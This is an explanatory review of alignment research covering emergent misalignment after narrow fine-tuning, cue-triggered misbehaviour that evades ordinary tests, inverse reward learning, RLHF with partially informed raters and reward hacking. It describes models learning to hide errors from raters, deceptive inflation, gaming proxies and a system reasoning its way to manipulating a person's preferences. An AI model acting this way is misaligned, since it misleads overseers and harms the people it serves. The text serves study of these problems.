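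Two of their tests support this explanation. In one, an instruction that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code had no protective effect. In the other, they taught a small Qwen model an invented association, that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in a toy setting that the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the more it changed what the model learned.

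The explanation is incomplete, however, because in the toy model inoculation would weaken the narrow habit along with the general one, but Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. The researchers think this may be because the instruction describes general malice and not the coding habit.

### Misbehaviour that returns on cue

The toy model also suggests that adding good examples removes the general tendency but strengthens the narrow one. If the data include harmless answers to non-medical prompts, with a target of 0, only *g* = 0 and *m* = 10 fits. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in real models, except that when a prompt resembled the bad training data, the models still misbehaved across many subjects, much as in the original experiment. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers in four of their tests.

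| Training data | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% (a user bored on a fishing trip) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% (answers in a Python format) |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% (answers in a Python format) |
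| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% (a teaching context) |

Mixing in 10% helpful chat data was enough to hide the misalignment from ordinary tests. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced the misalignment rate when the cue was present, which was still 22.3%. Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in, at least for GPT-4o. The results also depend on the model. In the teaching case, the same data and a similar cue produced a rate of only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

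Inoculation also left models with cues that triggered misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when later instructed to be maximally truth-seeking. The truth-seeking instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A developer who didn't know which cues to try could easily miss the problem.

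Some training choices weakened the cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then tested them with the same instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on self-written answers also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Both changes make the training more like MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

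Apparent cures for misalignment can also come from accidental features of the data, such as the length of answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which misaligned it, then reversed this with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated bad and good financial advice in training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. About 40 good examples seemed to restore the model and protect it against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so Wang and colleagues' result may still stand.

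### Text about AI in pretraining

If narrow training draws on characters that appeared in a model's pretraining text, changing that text might change the model's later behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text. One model was trained on the ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

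The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal either to its developers or to its own aims. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered the kinds of situation in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

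| Pretraining text | Questions related to the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit carried over to situations the documents did not cover. Bad examples did only modest harm, and none on questions about those other situations. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. Timing mattered less than expected. Adding a much smaller set of good documents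 only during the last 1% of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when good documents were present throughout.

This method had a small safety tax, the performance given up to make a system safer. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip, so Tice and colleagues did only one run per condition and can't say how much of the drop was chance. The questions test what a small model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what a capable model would do over a long task.

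Tice and colleagues reported that better pretraining text did not protect their models against emergent misalignment after narrow harmful fine-tuning. Pretraining text can therefore change a model's starting point without removing the tendency of later narrow training to affect its wider behaviour.

### What the tests measure

All these rates depend on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies reuse the original method, with from a few to about fifty questions, and that results shift with the choice of judge and thresholds. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, which may be scored as malice. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and leaves out items that overlap with the fine-tuning subject. Automatic judges are also imperfect.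 When Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.6.

Most of the training data are also artificial, typically written by a language model that researchers told to give bad answers. Experiments with human-written data have produced conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that such data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, and even the highest-voted answers made the models somewhat misaligned, though the lowest-voted ones had a larger effect. Part of the effect may therefore come from new training overwriting earlier safety training, whether or not the new answers are good.

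The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Most results come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open models with up to a few tens of billions of weights, and the best-known experiment on a company's own reinforcement learning comes from one company. Nobody has shown how the strength of the effect changes as models scale up to the most capable systems.

These experiments measure a model's outputs and don't directly observe its goals. An answer that praises tyranny doesn't show whether the model would pursue tyranny over time. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, could shift a fine-tuned model's average harmfulness score across a range of 52 to 74 points out of 100. That result is hard to explain by one settled aim that governs every answer, and fits better with the context-dependent habits that Belrose and Pope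 describe. It doesn't rule out a lasting aim in a more capable model, particularly one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Strengthening a persona component shows that the component influences what a model writes, but not whether the model has a goal.

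## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

The fine-tuning experiments showed what models did but not what, if anything, the models were pursuing. Developers have the same problem with people. They want an AI system to pursue what people intend, but much of their evidence of those intentions is behaviour, such as what people buy or which of two answers they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function behind behaviour.

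*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of what behaviour reveals about values to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising. Copying the behaviour would be simpler than recovering the cost function, but a copy is useful only while circumstances stay the same. A transport authority that knows only that a commuter drives to work can't tell what she would do if a railway opened. It would have to know how she values time, money and comfort.

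A reward function is identifiable from behaviour if complete knowledge of the behaviour would determine it uniquely. Most results in this field therefore assume unlimited data, so that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. If the observer is still uncertain about the reward function, more observation cannot help.

### Different rewards, same choices

Values are easiest to infer from behaviour when the agent always acts optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero to everything, because under that function every action is equally good and any behaviour is therefore optimal.

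An observer can simply refuse to consider the zero reward, but less obvious alternatives remain. One family of them, called potential shaping, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

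The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward more the later it comes. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses whether to walk from home to a café or a park, and must then walk home. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 0 for home, −10 for the café and 10 for the park.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 3 | 3 − 9 − 0 = −6 |
| Café to home | 0 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Home to park | 2 | 2 + 9 − 0 = 11 |
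| Park to home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Under R, the person likes the café slightly better than the park, while under R′ they hate arriving at the café and love arriving at the park. But a round trip to the café is worth 3 under R and −6 + (0.9 × 10) = 3 under R′, and a round trip to the park is worth 2 under both, so the person always goes to the café. The same cancellation happens on every route, because the Φ of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the Φ of the starting point.

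Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment unless one assumes more about how actions lead from state to state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that, even given certain kinds of knowledge about the environment, potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

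### What a second discount rate reveals

The two reward functions predict different choices if the person becomes less patient. With γ at 0.5, R still makes the café worth 3 and the park worth 2. Under R′, the café is now worth −6 + 5 = −1 and the park 11 − 5 = 6, so the person would switch to the park. Someone who watched the same person at both levels of patience could tell which reward function was right.

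Cao and colleagues worked out when this succeeds in general. Their agents are "entropy-regularised", meaning they earn a bonus for being unpredictable. As a result, they take every action some of the time, and better actions more often. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and one of two actions is a point better than the other, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. How often the agent takes each action therefore shows how much better one is than another, as well as which is best.

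Even so, behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify the rewards. For any policy that sometimes takes each available action, and any choice of numbers for how good it is to be in each state, exactly one reward function is consistent with both. With three states and two actions in each, for example, there are six unknown rewards. The action frequencies supply only three independent numbers, because the two frequencies in each state must add up to 1. This leaves three numbers free, one for each state.

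Suppose two such agents have the same reward function but different discount rates, or live in environments where actions have different effects. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice, as long as the situations differ enough that a certain system of linear equations has only trivial solutions. In the café example, a second discount rate would leave some ambiguity, because the person has no choice to make at the café or the park, so their behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward. If the two situations are nearly alike, the equations are nearly degenerate, and small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds results for three environments and an exact condition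 for the case in which only the discount rate varies.

An observer can learn more by designing the situations the agent faces. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who chooses how actions lead to states can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If the agent is known to be rational, such experiments can therefore remove most of the ambiguity about its reward.

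### When the ambiguity does no harm

Some ambiguity about the reward function does not need to be resolved. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a source of data as good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. For example, someone who wants only the best route for the walker above can use either R or R′. The paper examines the main sources of data in this way and finds that the ambiguity of most of them is harmless to someone who wants the best policy in the same environment.

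Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons made without error do not always reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose someone ranks three holidays without error, A over B over C. Their values could be 3, 2 and 0, or 100, 2 and 0. Given a choice between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, they should choose B under the first set of values (2 against 1.5) and the coin flip under the second (50 against 2), yet their ranking is the same in both cases. A judge who makes errors in the way RLHF usually assumes would reveal the difference by choosing A over B about 73% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. Errors help here only if they have exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error do not provide this information.

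A reward function that developers learn in one environment can also fail in another. Suppose a traveller often takes a ferry that arrives by day half the time and by night half the time, and her choices show that boarding is worth 4 points to her on average. Day and night arrivals could be worth 4 and 4, 10 and −2, or −92 and 100. If the timetable changes so that the ferry always arrives at night, boarding could be worth 4, −2 or 100, and the old data don't show which. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a broad class of data, including demonstrations. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any value, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that value. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads.

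These results assume that people's choices follow the model, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human choices rarely do.

### When the person may be irrational

The walker's second discount rate was informative only because both explanations treated the walker as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's good sense, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = *p*(R) and has to infer both R and *p* from it.

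Suppose a person eats cake every day. At least three pairs produce this behaviour, and they call for very different kinds of help:

| Explanation | How the person chooses | What the person wants | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Picks the most rewarding option | Cake is worth 1, no cake 0 | Buying more cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | Picks the least rewarding option | Cake is worth −1, no cake 0 | Taking the cake away |
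| No preference | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | Everything is worth 0 | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward function is. So without any assumption about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

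Watching the person in other situations does not help, because the policy already covers every situation and the observer is assumed to know all of it. A cake-hater who reliably does the worst thing by their own values will look exactly like a cake-lover in every environment and at any discount rate.

### How costly a wrong guess could be

There is a limit to how well an assistant can do by seeking a compromise that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved such a limit for a related problem, a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In their illustration, a robot gets a high reward in the shower that may be false. It could bake cakes instead, but the cake reward might be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human wants. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its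 regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

The proof compares a reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*. Let *M* be the most that any policy could earn under *R*, *m* the least, and *V* what the assistant's policy earns. If the person's real reward function is *R*, the assistant's regret is *M* − *V*. If it is −*R*, the most that any policy could earn is −*m* and the assistant earns −*V*, so its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so one of them is at least half that. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap between *M* and *m* gives the bound.

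Suppose buying cake is worth 1 to a cake-lover and −1 to a cake-hater, and taking it away is worth the opposite. An assistant that always buys cake has a regret of 0 with the lover and 2 with the hater. One that flips a coin to choose between buying and taking away has an expected regret of 1 with either, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

The bound applies only when the possible preferences conflict. If a person either loves cake or is indifferent to it, buying cake has no regret in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result for an agent that moves between two places, when the real goal might be to spend time in either one. Alternating between them loses half of the attainable value whichever goal is right. The bound also describes the worst case without measuring how likely it is. It therefore measures the loss from knowing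 nothing about a person, whereas almost everyone who deals with people knows something about them.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest, which formally means the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The idea that someone eats cake because they hate it and act against their own preferences seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect the razor to rule it out.

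Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. Any pair that fits the behaviour is itself a way of generating the behaviour, because a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") turns the pair into the policy. So the shortest description of the behaviour is hardly longer than the shortest pair. From that description, a few more instructions build each of three degenerate pairs:

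- a planner that ignores rewards and always follows the policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whatever pays least at once, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else

These are the general forms of the person with no preference, the cake-lover and the cake-hater. Each is nearly as short as any pair can be, and none contains information about particular human mistakes. Under the first two, the person never errs, while under the last, everything they do is an error.

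The reversed pair is even harder to rule out. Most people would explain the daily cake by saying that the person wants both pleasure and health but gives too much weight to today. If we flip the sign of the reward function and make the planner treat every reward as its negative, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour is the same, but this person wants misery and illness and is bad at getting them. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the explanation, and need not add anything, since a program that minimises costs is no longer than one that maximises benefits.

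Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single digit and all others are very long. The argument therefore applies only to languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as "take the largest" or "reverse the sign". Counting running time as well as length doesn't make Occam's razor work, because following a policy while ignoring rewards takes no longer than following the policy.

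The argument still relies on a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by showing how much detail a sensible explanation needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to give the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine, and count it as a bias, but not count paying more for better chocolate as one. They also argue that such judgements depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

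This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but the shortest description of a person's behaviour is long too. If brains do contain something like goals and a flawed procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them as well. A parallel argument would cause trouble for physics, since "the universe began empty, and the law is that everything which happened then happened" also fits all the evidence, and few physicists have given up on simple laws because of it. The parallel is only partial, because someone who wants to predict events can use any division into laws and starting conditions that predicts correctly, just as an observer who wants only to predict the cake-eater can use any of the three pairs. An assistant that wants to help needs to know which part of the program is the person's goal, which part is the flaw, and the sign of the goal. The argument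 about the sign doesn't rely on the conjecture.

### Assumptions that watching cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" to infer someone's values. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can derive from observed behaviour alone. One example is that people do not generally aim at their own misery, which rules out the reversed pair. Another is that what someone says they want on reflection counts for more than what they do when tired, which is relevant to the cake example.

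They link this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply statements about what ought to be. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related point by contrast with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. People attribute preferences to one another in order to satisfy those preferences, so accurate prediction cannot be the only test of whether an attribution is right. If so, the question of what the cake-eater really wants may have no settled answer until someone says what counts as a mistake. It would then differ from an unproved mathematical conjecture, which is already true or false before anyone finds a proof.

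People regularly infer what others want from how they behave. They see that a friend is eating too much cake out of stress, and other friends agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people who agree must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. This makes the problem look much less severe in practice, because developers don't have to invent the assumptions. People already hold them and express them constantly in advice, complaints, novels and court judgements. A system that learns from such judgements has evidence that the theorem excludes. It still has to assume that the judgements are a guide to what people want, and they vary with culture and with how someone words the question.

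The theorem concerns only behaviour, so looking inside the agent is another way around it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he will. The first Alice calls when she expects to win and the second when she expects to lose, so their reward functions in this hand are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's program could tell the two apart by checking whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

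Such a reader would have to know that the part labelled "estimate from the cards" does make that estimate, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Researchers can at least inspect every weight in an AI system, whereas from behaviour alone they may be unable to tell a schemer from a helpful model.

An assistant may also change the behaviour it learns from. Advertisers can push people into buying something and then take the purchase as proof that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a system could decide to manipulate what a person wants. Suppose it gives 99% credence to the theory that the person's present wants are their real ones, and 1% to the theory that whatever they pursue after manipulation is what they really want. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 on either theory. Turning them into someone with very easily satisfied wants is worth 5 on the first theory and 600 on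 the second. The expected value of manipulation is (0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 600) = 10.95, so the system would choose it over leaving the person alone. Lowering the credence in the second theory does not prevent this if some altered want is easy enough to satisfy, so the system's assumptions must rule the theory out or the designer must limit what the system may do.

### Learning the mistakes along with the wants

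There are many partial assumptions between perfect rationality and no assumption at all. The usual one is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. It fits many data sets better than perfect rationality does, but it goes badly wrong when the same mistake recurs. Suppose a person would, on reflection, prefer salad to cake by one point. Under noisy rationality, they would eat cake about 27% of the time, and the chance of their eating it thirty days in a row would be about one in 10^17. After a month of cake, an assistant using this model would be all but certain that the person prefers cake. A temptation that returns every afternoon would explain the month equally well, but the model doesn't allow for one.

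Researchers have therefore tried to infer biases and wants together. In work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that a person might have one of a few biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimated both the bias and the preferences. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues use a neural network to learn the planner itself. One version starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adapts it to fit someone who errs systematically. The other learns the planner from tasks in which the researchers already know what the person wants. Both versions need an assumption to rule out the degenerate pairs. The first assumes that people are not far from rational, and the second assumes that the researchers are right about what people want in the practice tasks. The second assumption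 is modest if the task is, say, to find the exit of a maze for a prize.

Mistakes can even reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, who would have to pass close to it to reach either of two rewards, one larger than the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the move reveals nothing about them. An optimist, who underestimates the danger, heads for the larger reward and so reveals which it is. The observer has to know that the person is an optimist, because an observer who assumes rationality would draw the wrong conclusion.

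The observer's ignorance also matters only where the remaining explanations call for different actions, as Skalse and colleagues emphasise for rational agents. An assistant unsure whether someone loves cake or is trying to give it up can still cook dinner, pay the gas bill and call an ambulance, because the person would want these either way. It can ask before buying cake. The worst-case bound is severe because it counts wants that nobody has, and a few widely shared assumptions rule out nearly all of them. The remaining cases are those in which sensible people disagree about whether a choice is a mistake, such as gambling, risky sports or staying in a hard job. Nobody has measured what share of the requests people would make of an AI system involves such cases. The share probably grows with capability, since a system that only drafts emails seldom has to decide whether its user's way of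 life is a mistake, while one that manages the user's affairs might have to every day.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF relies on comparisons between answers rather than on watching how people live, but raters can judge only what they see. A model may have searched the web, run programs and edited files before producing the few lines a rater reads.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF does not model this belief, so it learns how good events look to the rater.

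In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, failure −5 and not trying 0, and hiding errors subtracts a point because it makes later repairs harder. Installing openly is then worth 2.5 on average, and installing with hidden errors 1.5. When an open installation fails, the rater sees an error message and scores it −5. When a hidden one fails, the rater sees an empty log, just as if the assistant had never tried. If the rater thinks one in four empty logs hides a failure, an empty log looks worth −1.5. Suppose the rater also gives a reported success its full value of 10. Installing with hidden errors then looks worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1.5) = 4.25, more than the 2.5 for installing openly, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. This would change only if the rater thought more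 than five in six empty logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that does better in training by increasing the rater's overestimate of how well things went. They call the opposite error overjustification, and it comes from a rater who is too suspicious. If an empty log makes the rater assume that nothing happened, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but uses the whole hour, so the adviser learns more about that work but has no time left to discuss the next steps.

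They proved that, in a certain sense, these two errors are the only ways for the training to go wrong. If events fully determine the observations, and RLHF favours a policy that is not one of the truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not favour. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how bad it is. On those questions, they cite 2024 experiments by others, in which models trained on the judgements of people with limited time or information learned to mislead those people.

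Lang and colleagues proved that telling the learning algorithm what raters see and believe helps but may not be enough, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, comparisons reveal only their average value, say 9.5. The real values may be 10 without hiding and 9 with it, but −81 and 100 have the same average, and a system that learned the second pair would hide errors. This ambiguity doesn't always arise. In a similar example with a different package and a log that records nothing on success, they showed that the comparisons determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant.

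Lang and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF, and a version that was given the rater's beliefs, on a simulated rater in two tiny environments. Ordinary RLHF failed to choose the best action in all four test cases. The version given the rater's beliefs chose the best action in three, though one of these was luck because the theory left the answer open in that case. Real raters' beliefs are harder to obtain, because they differ from person to person and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result when no ambiguity remains.

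Once developers have chosen what to show the raters, the amount the comparisons can reveal is fixed, but developers can choose to show more. They can combine a few careful, full-access inspections with many cheap ones. They can also let raters question the model about what it did, but this works only if it answers honestly. Getting a model to report what it knows is an unsolved problem, according to Lang and colleagues.

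### Raters who disagree

Lang and colleagues assumed a single rater with one unchanging reward function. That is reasonable when every rater applies the same written rules, but less so when developers ask a crowd of people what they like. Lang and colleagues mention other research on crowds whose members want different things, on algorithms that run without data on which rater gave which answer, and on raters whose mood changes while they work.

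When nobody records who made each comparison, the pooled choices can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose half of the raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one by three points, and the other half prefer the gentle one by one point. Under the usual logistic model of noisy choice, the first group picks the blunt answer about 95% of the time and the second about 27%, which makes 61% overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives the blunt answer a lead of about 0.45 points. That matches neither group's preference nor the average of the two, which is a lead of one point. Raters who all preferred the blunt answer by 0.45 points would produce the same 61%.

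If half of users want bluntness and half want tact, developers could discover this by recording which rater made each choice and asking each rater about many pairs of answers. They could then give each user the style they like. Where one answer has to serve everybody, as with a rule about which requests to refuse, developers have to decide how much weight to give each group's wishes. More comparisons would measure those wishes more accurately, but the developers, or someone they answer to, would still have to set the weights.

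## Optimising an imperfect measure of what people want

Once developers have settled whose judgements count, they still need a number for training to raise. It might be a reward model's score, the share of tests a program passes, or the time people spend watching videos. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it is rarely exact. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a pattern in data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it", as *Embedded Agency* quotes him, when the aim of that pressure is control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it can happen:

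- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so the top scorers are partly lucky. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets some tall players who can't play.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, and strong optimisation leads to the extremes.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
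- Adversarial: an agent deliberately games the measure. The same paper warns that its models were too weak to do this, so its results may not hold for more capable ones.

The regressional kind is usually the mildest. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score ten points above the mean are on average five points above the mean on the goal itself. The score overstates the gain, but choosing by score still helps. The other three kinds can make things worse.

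### When a higher score can mean a worse result

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when optimising a proxy could do harm. It defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected reward under one function while lowering it under the other.

In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom. None of the eight cleaning plans earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner, so the reward and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic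 raises the reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the owner's total from 2 to 1.

The first reward also becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Robot's reward (attic, bedroom) | Owner's total (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

Training that moved the robot from the second policy to the first would raise its reward and leave the owner worse off.

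Any probability between a third and a half would expose the disagreement, not only 0.4. By the robot's reward, cleaning the attic is worth as much as cleaning the whole house half the time, and by the owner's total, it is worth as much as cleaning the whole house a third of the time. The general proof works the same way. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies form a scale on which every other policy has a position under each function. If a policy's two positions differ, a mixture between them scores higher than the policy under one function and lower under the other, which unhackability rules out. So the positions must match for every policy, which means the two functions rank all policies identically.

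That argument applies to agents that can pick a policy at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over these policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets leave room to vary every action probability slightly.

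By contrast, if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the original function towards one that reverses the order of two policies produces such a partner at the point where the two tie. This proves that a safe proxy exists, but a developer's own proxy may not be one. A developer choosing between ten finished models has a finite set, but training a language model adjusts the probabilities of its replies, so it searches the kind of set that the first theorem covers.

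Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find the pair. Harmless cases also qualify, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

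The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Developers can avoid it by restricting the set of policies, by limiting optimisation, or by training without a reward, for example by having a system imitate people. They can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy using feedback and shows that the corrected proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the corrected proxy. This is enough for a developer deciding whether to replace the first with the second.

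### Leaving something out

Many proxies omit things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, a proxy that includes only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

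| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

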